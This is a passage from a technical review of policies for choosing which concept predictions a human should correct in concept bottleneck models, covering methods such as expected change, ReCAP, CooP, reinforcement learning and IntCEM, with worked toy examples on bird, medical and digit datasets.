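The cost-aware score from the same work is closely related to expected change. It multiplies p(1 − p) by the difference between f's two possible outputs. Ignoring cost, it equals half the expected absolute change in the label probability whenever f's current output is the average of its outputs for the two answers, weighted by each answer's probability. CooP's influence term is also related to expected change.

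Zhang and colleagues derive their potential-gain score from the first-order approximation that calculus gives for a small change in the concept values:

change in f ≈ sum over concepts of (slope of f for the concept) × (true value − predicted value).

They rank concepts by the absolute value of each term. The true concept values are unknown, so they take the true class as given and assume a concept is present if its weight for that class is positive and absent otherwise. They also apply the score to a classifier that stores one yes-or-no template per class and picks the class whose template is nearest to the predicted concepts. There, a concept's score is the distance between its predicted value and its value in the true class's template.

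That assumption fails for the toy bird. All three concepts count against species B, so the score is calculated as if all three were absent, and the belly ranks first at 3 × 0.95 = 2.85. Zhang and colleagues' procedure then sets the belly to 0. This single "correction" changes the label to B, but it is false, because the bird has a pale belly. Their experiment on misclassified birds, skin lesions and everyday objects therefore shows how few edits it takes to steer a model to a known class. That is useful for explaining a mistake, but it is weak evidence about how many true answers a human would have to give.

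### Changes in the wrong direction

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues object that a policy of seeking the largest expected change is not guaranteed to move the prediction towards the correct class. This is true of individual cases. Suppose a bird of species B happens to have a barred wing, and g makes the same predictions for it as for the toy bird. The policy still selects the wing, the human truthfully answers "yes", and the probability of the wrong species rises from 0.68 to 0.88.

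In decision theory, the value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from knowing an answer before deciding. Suppose the probabilities are calibrated, including the label probabilities after each answer. If the wing is plain, the model picks B and is right 88.5% of the time. If it is barred, the model picks A and is right 87.7% of the time. On average, the model would be right 0.3 × 0.885 + 0.7 × 0.877 = 87.9% of the time. Without the question, it would always pick A and be right 64.8% of the time. Asking therefore raises expected accuracy by 23 percentage points, even though the model would still be wrong about 12% of the time after a "yes".

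A human's answer about a concept can't reduce expected accuracy when the model's probabilities are right, because the model could always ignore the answer and keep its old label. In *ReCAP*, Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues (2026) prove a related result. They measure label uncertainty by the Gibbs error, the chance that two labels drawn independently from the model's distribution differ. If the label probabilities given the answers are exact, the misclassification rate is at most the average Gibbs error, so reducing uncertainty lowers this upper bound.

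The reply is sound if the concept predictor g and the label predictor f are both calibrated, and f stays calibrated on inputs that mix human answers with machine predictions. These conditions are hard to meet, jointly trained models are the most likely to fail them because of leakage, and the objection still applies to those models.

The question with the larger expected change is also not always the more useful one. Suppose the chance of A is 0.75, and one question would move it to 0.51 or 0.99 with equal probability. Another would move it to 0.45 with probability 0.2 and to 0.825 with probability 0.8. The first question has the larger expected change (a KL divergence of 0.188 nats, against 0.054), but the model picks A either way. The second sometimes changes the label to B and raises expected accuracy from 75% to 77%, so it is the better choice if only one question remains. With more questions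 to come, the first might still be worth asking, because if the answer lowers the chance to 0.51, the next question could more easily change the label.

### Concepts that help only in pairs

All of these scores, except responsiveness over sets, evaluate one question at a time. A policy that follows them is greedy because, like the greedy oracle, it considers only the next step. It can fail badly when two concepts are informative only together.

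The standard example is an exclusive-or. Suppose two findings each occur in half of all patients, independently, and a disease is present when exactly one of them is. The chance of disease is 50% before any question, and it is still 50% after learning whether one finding is present, because the disease then depends entirely on the other. Each finding alone therefore has an information gain of zero and a value of zero, even though the two together determine the diagnosis. A greedy policy will choose any third finding that is even slightly informative first, and it may use up its budget of questions before it reaches the pair.

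With two labels, a linear f can't represent an exclusive-or, so this pure form of the problem arises only with a more flexible label predictor. Responsiveness can find the pair if the budget allows sets of two, because the correct values of both findings would flip the label half the time. But searching all the sets soon takes a lot of computation.

Another option is to keep the greedy policy but change what it maximises. Golovin and Krause (2010) proved that greedy choice is close to the best possible plan if the objective meets two conditions. The first, which they called *Adaptive Submodularity*, is diminishing returns, meaning that the expected benefit of a question never grows as other answers come in. The second is that the expected benefit is never negative. Information gain breaks the first condition in the exclusive-or example, where the second finding provides no information at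 the start and one bit once the first is known.

When both conditions hold, a greedy policy with k questions achieves on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best adaptive policy achieves with k questions. Because returns diminish, the best policy's k questions can together add at most k times what the greedy policy's next question adds, so each greedy question closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap between the two policies. After k questions, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of its original size, which is never more than 1/e. *Adaptive Submodularity* extends the result to questions with different costs, provided the policy ranks them by expected benefit per unit of cost.

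### An objective with a guarantee

ReCAP, Nahiduzzaman and colleagues' method, uses an objective of this kind. It considers every possible pattern of concept values together with the diagnoses that can go with it, and links any two patterns that have different diagnoses. The weight of a link is twice the product of the two patterns' probabilities. Each answer rules out some patterns and removes their links. Once no links remain, all the remaining patterns have the same diagnosis, so no more questions are needed.

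The exclusive-or example has four equally likely patterns and four links, each with a weight of 1/8. The first answer rules out two patterns and leaves one link. The first question therefore removes three quarters of the total weight, although its information gain is zero, and the second question removes the rest.

ReCAP doesn't have to list the patterns, because the weight that remains after a set of answers is

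(probability of those answers)² × (Gibbs error of the diagnosis given those answers).

The method selects the concept with the smallest sum of p(a)³ × (Gibbs error after a) over the possible answers a. Two of the three factors of p(a) come from the squared probability in the formula above, and the third comes from averaging over answers. One small network estimates p(a), and another predicts the diagnosis from the answers so far.

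This objective favours questions that split the cases evenly, even if they have no bearing on the diagnosis. A coin toss would leave half the patterns, just as one finding of the exclusive-or pair does, and would get exactly the same score. In simulations by Nahiduzzaman and colleagues, the eight concepts were an exclusive-or pair, three rare findings that were decisive when present, and three weak cues. Information gain selected the rare findings first, and its accuracy stayed between 0.70 and 0.81 for two to seven questions. ReCAP reached 0.80 with two questions and at least 0.81 from the third on, close to the 0.84 available from all eight. But with only one question, ReCAP was right 51% of the time, against 62% for information gain. Information gain also did better when the interaction between the paired findings was weak or absent.

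The 63% guarantee applies to the weight of links removed, not to diagnostic accuracy, and it assumes exact probabilities. If the estimated benefit of every question is within ε of the truth, the guarantee weakens by at most 2kε. Actual performance can be much better. On the knee X-rays, with ten concepts and 1,203 test images, Nahiduzzaman and colleagues could compute the best adaptive policy exactly, and ReCAP achieved at least 98.9% of its value at every budget. So choosing each question for its immediate benefit loses very little there, at least for this objective.

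A model can reach the right diagnosis from wrongly predicted concepts, and a clinician who checks the explanation will then find false evidence. The main results show how often this happens. Across five medical datasets (eye photographs, breast ultrasound, skin lesions, knee X-rays and blood cells), 27.1% of the correct diagnoses from the strongest competing method, which selects concepts by information gain, rested on at least one wrong concept. ReCAP reduced the figure to 9.6%, with an average accuracy of 85.8% against 83.8%.

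Much of this improvement probably comes from shorter explanations, which contain fewer concepts that could be wrong. ReCAP's explanations averaged 2.0 concepts and the competitor's averaged 4.7. In the simulations, where every concept was equally error-prone, all methods were about equally reliable at the same length. But on the blood cell images, ReCAP stayed above 90% reliability at budgets from two to ten concepts while the others generally declined, so it also seems to choose concepts that the machine predicts well. ReCAP can treat a concept as unanswered when the concept predictor is too uncertain, and it gives low priority to concepts that are likely to go unanswered.

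The explanation can include fewer concepts than were consulted, because ReCAP removes concepts at the end if the diagnosis barely changes without them. On the knee X-rays, it consulted 5.4 concepts on average and kept 2.9.

ReCAP selects among concepts that a machine has predicted. No method in the comparison received human input, so the results don't show how much accuracy a person's answers would recover. A person could supply the answers instead, and the guarantee would still apply if the person always gave the same answer about the same image and the probabilities described that person's answers. But a policy for correcting a concept bottleneck model starts with g's probabilities for every concept, and ReCAP doesn't use them, because it bases each choice only on the answers it has already collected.

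## Cooperative prediction and corrections of unequal cost

The uncertainty score starts with the toy bird's bill because g is unsure about it. The expected-change score starts with the wing because the answer could change the label. Neither takes account of the fact that some questions need more time or expertise than others. Cooperative prediction (CooP), the policy that Chauhan and colleagues proposed, puts all of this into one sum. Each concept that the human hasn't yet answered gets the score

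α × uncertainty + β × influence − γ × cost,

and the policy selects the concept with the highest score. The weights α, β and γ are positive numbers that researchers tune for each dataset.

### How CooP chooses a question

The uncertainty term is the entropy of g's probability for the concept, after recalibration. The influence term looks at the leading label, which is the answer the model would give now:

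influence = | average probability of the leading label after the answer − its probability now |.

The average weights each possible answer by the probability g gives it. For the toy bird, the leading label is A, with a probability of 0.681. Averaged over the two possible answers about the wing, that probability is 0.648, so the wing's influence is 0.033.

Entropy, influence and cost have different units, so CooP rescales each to run from 0 to 1 over the tuning data. Suppose entropy ranges from 0 to 1 bit in those data and influence from 0 to 0.1. If all costs are equal and α = β = 1, the toy bird's scores are as follows.

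| Concept | Entropy (bits) | Influence | Rescaled influence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wing | 0.88 | 0.033 | 0.33 | 1.21 |
| bill | 0.99 | 0.0004 | 0.004 | 1.00 |
| belly | 0.29 | 0.0015 | 0.015 | 0.30 |

CooP selects the wing, the human says it is plain, and the model's answer changes to B after one question. If the weight β were less than about a third of the weight α, CooP would select the bill first, as the uncertainty score does.

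The full procedure for one image is a loop:

1. Run g once and recalibrate its probabilities.
2. Score every concept that the human hasn't answered and select the highest.
3. If its cost fits in the remaining budget, ask the human and replace the predicted value with the answer. Otherwise stop.
4. Run f again to find the new leading label, and return to step 2.

In the plain model, an answer leaves the other concepts' entropies unchanged, so only their influence terms can change. Once the toy bird's wing is known to be plain, the belly's influence rises from 0.0015 to 0.010, but the bill still has the higher total, so CooP selects the bill next. By then, no answer about the bill or the belly could change the label from B. The bill scores well because CooP adds its terms, so high uncertainty can make up for a lack of influence. A score that multiplies its terms, like the one in *Measuring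 What Matters*, is close to zero for an irrelevant concept, however uncertain that concept is.

When costs differ, Step 3 ends the procedure if the highest-scoring question costs more than the remaining budget, even if a lower-cost question would still fit. For example, if the budget is 5 and asking about the wing costs 10, CooP could select the wing and stop without asking anything.

On CUB, each of the 28 questions covers a group of attributes, such as wing colour, and has several possible answers. Entropy can reach 2 bits for a question with four possible answers but only 1 bit for a yes-or-no question, so the uncertainty term tends to favour questions with more options.

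### Tuning the weights

Doubling all three weights leaves the ranking unchanged, so only their ratios matter. That leaves two numbers to tune, or one if all costs are equal. Rescaling the scores lets researchers search a similar range of weights on every dataset. It adds no flexibility, because stretching a score has the same effect as changing its weight.

CooP has little to tune, so it needs few examples. Chauhan and colleagues found that less than 20% of the CUB validation set was enough, or fewer than about 240 photographs. The policy works on top of a trained model and does not depend on how g and f were trained. However, after tuning the weights, Chauhan and colleagues retrained the model on the training and validation images together. On CUB, the final model was trained on a quarter more images than the one used for tuning, so its probabilities may differ somewhat, and the best weights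 may too.

When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used CooP as a baseline, they tried the values 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 for both α and β and kept the pair with the best validation curve. The search took up to 45 minutes, even though they checked the curve at only four points. Because they set γ to zero, only the ratio of α to β mattered. The 16 pairs contain only seven different ratios, so the search could have taken less than half as long. After tuning, CooP took 4.8 milliseconds to choose a question on CUB, compared with 2.9 for the uncertainty score.

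Chauhan and colleagues also tested the uncertainty and influence terms separately. Each beat the greedy fixed order on its own, and the two together beat either one. On the validation images, the combination should do at least about as well as the better term, because tuning can reduce the other term's weight to almost nothing. The improvement on new images is therefore better evidence that the two terms carry different information. With equal costs, Chauhan and colleagues report accuracy gains of 5–10% over competing policies after five questions.

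### Decisive questions with zero influence

The influence formula as printed is flawed because it averages over the answers before taking the absolute value. A rise in the leading label's probability under one answer can therefore cancel a fall under the other.

For example, a model might have a single concept, to which g gives a probability of 0.5, and compute the chance of A as sigmoid(6 × concept − 3). The chance of A is then 0.5. A "yes" would raise it to 0.95 and a "no" would lower it to 0.05. Either answer would nearly settle the classification, but the influence is zero because the two outcomes average to 0.5. CooP would give the same score to another concept that also had a probability of 0.5 but had no effect on the label.

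The expected-change score avoids this problem because it measures the size of the change for each answer before averaging. CooP's influence term could do the same. It would then be 0.45 for the decisive concept. For the toy bird, it would be 0.307 for the wing, 0.059 for the belly and 0.022 for the bill.

Partial cancellation is normal, though exact cancellation is probably rare. If a model's probabilities are consistent with one another, the current probability of a label equals the average of its probabilities over the possible answers, so the printed influence would be zero for every concept. In practice it differs from zero only because f treats a probability as an ordinary input and the sigmoid is curved, so the term measures the effect of that curvature.

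For a concept with a small weight w in a two-label model, the printed influence is approximately

½ × w² × s(1 − s) × |1 − 2s| × p(1 − p),

where s is the current chance of the leading label and p is g's probability for the concept. For the toy bird's bill this gives 0.0004, the same as the exact calculation. Two of the factors are sensible, since w² favours concepts that matter to f and p(1 − p) favours uncertain ones. This may be why the term is still useful. But |1 − 2s| falls to zero when the two labels are tied, which is when a correction is most likely to change the answer.

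The released code may take the absolute value before averaging, in which case Chauhan and colleagues' results would not have this flaw. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, who ported that code to another library, describe the influence term as the expected change in the probability of the predicted class, which fits either version. The influence term alone beat the fixed order, so whatever the code computes must carry useful information.

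Even with the absolute value inside the average, the influence term has another weakness, because it tracks only one label. Suppose the leading species has a probability of 40% and two rivals have 30% each. One answer would move all of the second rival's probability to the first, raising it to 60%, and the other answer would do the reverse. Either answer changes the predicted species, but the influence is zero because the original leader stays at 40%. The expected-change score would be 0.42, higher than for any of the toy bird's concepts. Similar cases seem likely on CUB, where many of the 200 species look alike.

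### Subtracting cost, dividing by it, or capping it

CooP subtracts cost from a concept's score. A policy can instead divide the expected benefit by the cost, or ignore cost when ranking and stop at a cap. Suppose asking about the toy bird's wing costs 10, while asking about the belly or the bill costs 1 each. The table applies each rule to the expected-change scores.

| Rule | Wing | Belly | Bill | First question |
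|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap only | 0.282 | 0.038 | 0.001 | wing |
| Divide by cost | 0.028 | 0.038 | 0.001 | belly |
| Subtract 0.01 × cost | 0.182 | 0.028 | −0.009 | wing |
| Subtract 0.03 × cost | −0.018 | 0.008 | −0.029 | belly |

Division changes the first question from the wing to the belly. Whether this is an improvement depends on the budget. With 10 units for this one bird, asking about the belly leaves 9, which is not enough to ask about the wing, so the model keeps its wrong answer. Asking about the wing first would have corrected it. But if ten birds with the same predictions share the 10 units and the probabilities are calibrated, asking about all ten bellies adds 0.39 correct answers on average, while asking about one wing adds 0.23.

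So division works well when each question uses a small part of the budget, but it can fail badly when a single question uses most of it. In the knapsack problem, where one fills a bag of limited size with the most valuable items, a standard remedy is to compare the items chosen by value per unit of size with the single most valuable item that fits, and keep whichever is worth more. A similar check would help with the toy bird.

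Subtracting cost from benefit requires a weight on cost, while dividing benefit by cost does not. In the table, the choice changes when this weight passes 0.027. In CooP the weight is γ, and its best value probably depends on the budget, because cost matters a great deal when there is time for only a few questions and hardly at all when there is time for nearly every one.

The two rules also respond differently to overhead. Suppose each question takes an extra 5 units, because the person has to read it and find the right part of the image. The wing now takes 15 units and the belly 6. Dividing gives 0.019 for the wing and 0.006 for the belly, so the wing moves back to first place. This makes sense, because the wing now takes only 2.5 times as many units as the belly. Subtraction with the same γ lowers every score by the same extra amount, so the ranking doesn't change.

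A question with no expected benefit scores zero under division, whatever it costs, but under subtraction it can rank above a useful question that costs more if γ is large enough.

Subtracting cost from benefit has a clearer meaning when both are in the same unit. Suppose a wrong species does as much harm as 50 units of cost. With calibrated probabilities, asking about the wing raises expected accuracy by 23.1 percentage points, which is worth 11.6 units, for a net gain of 1.6. Asking about the belly raises it by 3.9 points, for a net gain of 0.95. If a wrong species did only 40 units of harm, the wing question would cost more than it was worth and only the belly question would be justified. This version also gives a reason to stop when no remaining question is worth its cost. CooP only compares scores with one another, so it continues even if they are all negative, until the next question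 no longer fits in the budget.

### CooP with unequal costs

Chauhan and colleagues tested CooP with unequal costs on three datasets. They gave each concept a random cost between 1 and 7 in CUB (birds) and OAI (knee X-rays), and used costs of 1, 3 and 10 set by experts in CheXpert (chest X-rays). They describe some of the 13 chest X-ray findings as easy for a non-expert to recognise, such as a support device in the patient's body. Others, such as an enlarged heart, need a nurse or a physician, and the rest need a radiologist.

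CooP did better than the competing policies at the same total cost. Chauhan and colleagues report these results only as curves, so it is hard to tell how much of the advantage came from the cost term and how much from CooP choosing better concepts, as it already did when costs were equal. Setting γ to zero while keeping the unequal costs would separate the two effects.

Random costs probably make the cost term look more useful than it would be in practice. When cost is unrelated to usefulness, some useful questions will have low costs, and a policy that accounts for cost can select them. Real costs may rise with usefulness, because details that are hard for a machine to detect are often hard for a person too.

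The CheXpert costs are more realistic, but the simulated answers all come from labels extracted from radiologists' reports. The answer for a finding that costs 1 is therefore also based on a radiologist's reading. A non-expert would presumably make more mistakes, and none of the three ways of including cost accounts for that.

Chauhan and colleagues also assume that a question's cost doesn't depend on what the human has already answered. This is a reasonable simplification for the bird data, where costs are random. In a hospital, much of the cost of a radiologist's first answer is the time spent opening and studying the image, so a second answer about the same image should cost less. A policy that accounted for this would group the radiologist's questions together. CooP assigns each question a cost of 10, so it might never ask the first.

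### Human time and computing time

The policies also differ in how much computing they need. Shin and colleagues write the total cost of n corrections chosen by expected change as

time for g + (2k + 2) × time for f + n × time for a human answer,

where k is the number of concepts. Random choice has the same formula with a single run of f, so expected change needs 2k + 1 extra runs. On CUB these take about a hundredth of the 0.7 seconds that a human answer takes, so expected change pays for its extra computing if it saves one question in every hundred photographs.

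When Shin and colleagues plotted the CUB results against total time, the policies kept the same order as when they counted corrections. To see when the order would change, they varied the ratios between the three times on synthetic data with 100 concepts, letting g take as long as 100 runs of f. If a human answer took as long as one run of g, the extra runs of f would take as long as two answers. If an answer took a hundredth of that time, the extra runs would take as long as 201 answers, more than the 100 needed to ask about every concept. Random choice then beats expected change, as Shin and colleagues found when they made human answers quick enough.

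They suggest that this could happen with very large models or very cheap labour, though they consider it hypothetical. A large g alone would not cause it, because every policy runs g exactly once per image. In their experiments, f became slower along with g because they held the ratio between the two fixed. The outcome depends on how long f takes compared with a person, and in most concept bottleneck models f is a small network or a single layer.

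The differences between human answers matter more. The 0.7 seconds is an average: Shin and colleagues divided the time crowdworkers spent on each group of attributes by the number of attributes in the group. Someone who picks a wing colour from a list in effect answers several yes-or-no questions at once, so a separate question about one attribute would probably take longer than 0.7 seconds.

In a more detailed version, Shin and colleagues used the average annotation time at each step of the ranking instead of one overall average. Expected change still beat random choice, but it selected the slow concepts first. The paper doesn't explain why. The expected-change score favours concepts for which g's predictions are uncertain, and people may also take longer to judge those concepts. Because it selects slow concepts first, expected change looks somewhat better on a correction curve measured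 in questions than on one measured in seconds. CooP's cost term could correct for this if its costs came from recorded times. The CUB experiment doesn't test this, because its costs were random and unrelated to how long a feature takes to judge.

### Information per unit of cost

The more recent *Seeing Is Not Enough* (Liu and Wang, 2026) selects the question with the largest expected fall in entropy per unit of cost. Its system starts with a tongue photograph and a pulse reading, and assigns a probability to each of 33 syndromes in traditional Chinese medicine. It can then ask about 32 symptoms that a photograph can't show. The system is not a concept bottleneck model, because an answer updates the syndrome probabilities directly by Bayes' rule instead of replacing a predicted concept. The tongue photographs are real, but the pulse readings and patients' answers are simulated, and the syndromes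 are assigned to the photographs rather than diagnosed in the people photographed.

Before asking any questions, the system picked the assigned syndrome in 46.4% of 2,599 cases. After questions with a total cost of 12, it did so in 65.8%. A fixed order with the same starting probabilities and budget reached 59.4%. Liu and Wang built the fixed order from the same measure, average information gain per unit of cost over the training cases, so the difference of about six percentage points shows the value of adapting to the case. Both policies divided by cost, so the comparison doesn't show the value of doing that. The 32 questions cost 33.2 in total, an average of 1.04, which suggests that most costs are close to 1 and that dividing by them seldom changes the order. Liu and Wang assigned these costs as weights rather than measuring consultation time.

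A stopping rule could avoid much of the cost of asking questions. Asking all 32 questions gave an accuracy of 65.5%, no better than the 65.8% reached at a cost of 12, so almost two thirds of the full cost brought no gain in accuracy. In 45% of cases, the system's confidence in one syndrome reached 80%, at an average cost of 3.7, and that syndrome was correct in 84% of those cases.

Liu and Wang also compared two responses to answers that contradict the first prediction. The system could stop and refer the case for review, or keep asking and report a syndrome only if new answers strongly supported it. Continuing raised the average cost per case from 20.2 to 31.0, while the share of cases that ended with a report rose only from 7.75% to 8.34%. For most of these cases, a referral looks like the better use of the patient's time.

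Wrong answers lowered accuracy far more than missing ones. When Liu and Wang withheld 20% of the answers, accuracy after all the questions fell from 65.5% to 62.4%, but when they reversed 20% of them, it fell to 51.3%. If non-experts often misjudge a finding on a chest X-ray, their answers could be a poor choice even at a tenth of a radiologist's price.

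## Policies learned from data

CooP uses data only to weight its three terms, whose formulas its designers chose. Other policies learn more from data. The simplest learns one list of concepts and follows it for every image. The most elaborate is a neural network trained alongside the concept predictor g and the label predictor f.

### A fitted fixed order

Chauhan and colleagues fitted a fixed order greedily, adding the most helpful remaining concept at each step. For the 28 attribute groups in CUB, this means scoring 28 + 27 + … + 1 = 406 candidates, which takes little computation because g needs to run only once per image. This order beat random choice on the bird photographs, chest X-rays and knee X-rays.

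How well a learned order works depends on the criterion used to fit it. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tried two criteria on IntCEM, a model described below. One order starts with the concepts that g mispredicts most often, and the other with those whose correction most improves label accuracy. Correcting a quarter of the groups on CUB gave 86.9% accuracy with the first order, 89.4% with the second and 88.5% with random choice. Sorting by error rate can therefore be worse than choosing at random, because a concept that g often mispredicts may have little effect on the label.

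A fixed order can also beat adaptive policies when the same concepts matter in every case. In the MNIST-Add task, the model sees twelve handwritten digits and predicts whether they add up to at least 30. The first four digits range from 0 to 2, the next four from 0 to 4, and the last four from 0 to 9. The last four are therefore harder to recognise and contribute more to the sum in every case. After three corrections, the order fitted to label accuracy reached an AUC of 95.1%, against 93.2% for CooP. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

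*Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) fits its correction order with a criterion called minimum redundancy, maximum relevance, which favours concepts that are informative about the label and overlap little with those already on the list. The model also has a separate label predictor for each budget, meaning the number of concepts to be corrected. With 112 concepts, after 16 corrections, the predictor matched to that budget reached 88.7% accuracy, while the one built for all 112 corrections reached 83.0%. After 32 corrections, the matched predictor reached 98.5% and the one built for all 112 reached 91.9%. The same concepts were corrected in each comparison, so the whole gain came from the matched label predictors.

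### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and learns which ones bring the most reward in the long run. Shim, Hwang and Yang (2017), in *Why Pay More When You Can Pay Less*, applied it to cases such as a patient whose symptoms and test results are mostly unknown at the start. At each step, the policy receives the values collected so far and a mask that marks which ones are known. It can then request one more value or stop. Each request earns a reward of minus its cost, and stopping earns minus the classifier's loss on the final prediction. The total reward is therefore

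−(loss of the final prediction + total cost of the values requested).

The policy is a network Q that estimates the total future reward of each action in each state. If action a in state s earns reward r and leads to state s′, training moves Q(s, a) towards

r + the largest Q(s′, a′) over the possible next actions a′.

The second term comes from an older copy of the network, which keeps the target stable. The target includes the value of later questions, so this method can in principle find two concepts that are informative only as a pair, which a greedy policy misses. The classifier learns at the same time from incomplete cases, and sharing some of its layers with Q worked better than sharing all or none.

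The penalty set for each question largely determines how many questions the policy selects. Suppose the loss for the toy bird is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true species, and the probabilities are calibrated. Asking about the wing lowers the expected loss by about 0.28, which is the question's information gain. If the penalty is 0.3 per question, the best policy is to stop at once. At 0.1, it is to ask about the wing and then stop. At 0.02, it is to ask about the wing, and then about the belly only if the wing is barred. A different budget requires a different penalty, which means retraining the policy.

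Chauhan and colleagues adapted the 2018 version of this method to concept corrections. Their policy chose which true concept values to request, and it also received image features from a network trained on general photographs. They searched for the best cost, between 0.00001 and 0.06, separately for each number of questions. On the birds and the knee X-rays, accuracy started low and then rose quickly. On the knee X-rays, it was slightly higher than CooP's after the first few questions. On the chest X-rays, the method did no better than random choice.

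Chauhan and colleagues attribute the method's poor results to its need for data and to the cost having to be fixed in training. Lack of data is a plausible problem on CUB, which has 4,796 training photographs. When they tuned the image features to the task, the policy severely overfitted, meaning that it did well on the training images but not on new ones. But a shortage of data can't easily explain the worst result, which was on the chest X-rays, because that dataset was by far the largest of the three, with 178,731 training images. The comparison also doesn't isolate the quality of the questions, because the method used its own classifier and weaker image features, which account for its low accuracy before any question was asked.

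### Imitating the greedy oracle

Another approach, called behavioural cloning, trains a network to copy a policy that already makes good choices. One such policy is the greedy oracle. It uses the true label and concepts to pick the best next correction, so it can run on training images but not on new cases. The network can learn to predict the oracle's choice from information that is available on new cases.

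Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained a policy to imitate an oracle on an already trained model. They picked a training image at random, corrected a random number of its concepts, and recorded which concept the oracle would correct next. After 5,000 demonstrations, the policy did no better than random choice on CUB for the first half of the corrections.

The way the demonstrations were sampled may be part of the problem. The number of concepts already corrected was spread evenly from none to all, so only about a quarter of the demonstrations had fewer than a quarter of the concepts corrected. The policy learns from these which concepts to ask about early, when the choice matters most. Late in the sequence, the model is usually right already, and the oracle's choice between concepts is close to arbitrary.

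An imitator also learns how often the oracle prefers a concept but not by how much, a weakness that more demonstrations wouldn't fix. Suppose that, among photographs that look alike to the imitator, the oracle narrowly prefers the wing in 60% and strongly prefers the belly in 40%. The imitator learns to choose the wing, although asking about the belly is better on average.

### Training the policy with the model

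IntCEM, short for intervention-aware concept embedding model, learns its policy ψ together with g and f. It builds on the concept embedding model (CEM), which represents each concept by vectors instead of a single number. From the image, the model computes two vectors for concept i, one for "present" (vᵢ⁺) and one for "absent" (vᵢ⁻), each with 16 numbers in these experiments. If g gives the concept a probability of pᵢ, the label predictor receives the mixture

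pᵢ × vᵢ⁺ + (1 − pᵢ) × vᵢ⁻.

A correction replaces pᵢ with 1 or 0, so f receives one of the two vectors unmixed. Both vectors are computed from the image, so the input to f can still contain other information about the image after the correction, unlike in the plain model.

Each training step simulates a session with a human:

1. Correct a random quarter of the concepts, on average, to create a starting point.
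2. Draw a number of further corrections T, from 1 up to a limit that rises from 2 to 6 during training.
3. Let ψ pick a concept, fill in its true value, update the input to f, and repeat until there are T new corrections.
4. Compare the label predictions at the start and the end of this sequence with the true label.

The training loss has three terms:

λ_roll × rollout loss + prediction loss + λ_concept × concept loss.

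The rollout loss trains ψ to imitate the greedy oracle. At every step of the sequence it is minus the logarithm of the probability that ψ gives to the oracle's choice, averaged over the T steps. The concept loss is the usual penalty for wrong concept predictions. The prediction loss is

(label loss at the start + γᵀ × label loss at the end) / (1 + γᵀ),

with γ = 1.1. After one correction, the end of the sequence gets 52% of the weight, and after six it gets 64%. A mistake therefore costs the model more after it has received more help.

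### How gradients reach the policy

Training on the prediction loss can also teach ψ which questions lead to a correct label, but this requires calculating how a small change in ψ would change the loss. Choosing a single concept prevents this calculation, because a tiny change in the probabilities usually leaves the choice unchanged and otherwise switches it abruptly to another concept.

The Gumbel-Softmax method avoids this problem. If ψ gives the toy bird's wing, belly and bill probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, their logarithms are −0.51, −2.30 and −1.20. The method adds a separate random number to each, equal to −ln(−ln u), with u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Picking the largest total then selects each concept with exactly the probability ψ gave it. If the random numbers are 0.2, 0.5 and 1.5, the totals are −0.31, −1.80 and 0.30, so the method selects the bill.

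A softmax function then turns the totals into positive shares that add up to 1, here 0.33, 0.07 and 0.60. In the forward calculation, the model corrects only the bill. In the backward calculation, which computes the gradients, training behaves as if the model had corrected each concept in proportion to its share. This is an approximation, but the signal is usable. If correcting the wing a little more and the bill a little less would have lowered the label loss, training raises the wing's probability.

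The calculation also requires the effect of a partial correction on f's input, which is easy to compute because the corrected value is a weighted average of the predicted and true values.

ψ therefore learns both from the oracle's choices and from the label loss. Even with λ_roll set to zero, which removes the imitation, IntCEM overtook an ordinary CEM on CUB within five corrections.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also tried this training on plain concept bottleneck models. When f took probabilities as input, the training did not help and sometimes did harm. When f took logits, it helped after many corrections, but results varied widely between training runs. They suggest this is because a correction in the plain model replaces g's output with a constant, which stops gradients from reaching g through that concept.

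### Better questions and better use of answers

IntCEM could do well after corrections because ψ picks better questions, or because the model makes better use of any answer. To separate these two effects, the table gives label accuracy (AUC for MNIST-Add) after corrections to a quarter of the concept groups. The first four result columns use the same trained IntCEM and differ only in how the questions are chosen. The last column shows a model trained with random corrections instead of ψ's and also tested with random questions.

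| Dataset | Random | CooP | Learned policy ψ | Imitation after training | Trained and tested with random corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 88.5 | 94.7 | 94.1 | 88.4 | 88.5 |
| CUB with 22 concepts | 78.3 | 82.3 | 81.7 | 79.1 | 78.2 |
| CelebA (faces) | 42.3 | 50.7 | 47.6 | 48.5 | 33.5 |
| MNIST-Add | 93.8 | 93.2 | 94.8 | 93.2 | 93.8 |

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues describe the learned policy as equal to CooP or better. That is true on MNIST-Add and roughly true on CUB, but on the face dataset CooP was ahead by three points, and by 3.5 after half the concepts were corrected. CooP, a weighted sum with one ratio to tune, is about as good at choosing which concepts to correct as a network trained with the whole model. The fitted fixed order, at 95.1%, narrowly beat both on MNIST-Add.

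They also conclude that learning the policy with the model gives better questions than training it by imitation afterwards. The gap on CUB is large, but ψ had far more training data. The imitator was trained on 5,000 demonstrations, while ψ was trained on more than a million sequences (about 4,800 photographs in each of roughly 224 passes), with the oracle's choice available at every step. An imitator with as much data might do much better. On the faces, which have only six concepts, the imitator was slightly ahead of ψ after a quarter of the corrections and behind it after half.

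The last column shows what ψ contributes during training. On CUB, the model trained with random corrections handled random questions just as well as the one trained with ψ, so ψ contributed almost nothing. An ordinary CEM reached only 84.1% with random questions, although it was also trained with random corrections. IntCEM's advantage of about four points therefore probably comes from its heavier penalty for mistakes after corrections. Choosing questions with either ψ or CooP, instead of at random, adds about six more points.

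On the faces, the model trained with ψ's corrections did nearly nine points better under random questions than the one trained with random corrections. The gap was larger once the human had corrected every concept, when the order of the questions no longer matters. IntCEM reached 70.0%, the version trained with random corrections 53.4%, and the ordinary CEM 48.1%. Better questions at test time cannot explain any of these differences.

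On CUB, ψ often started with the colour of the upperparts or the size of the bird, but its early choices often changed when the same model design was trained from different random starting values. Several orders may be about equally good, so a learned order is weak evidence about which attributes matter most.

### Leakage in IntCEM

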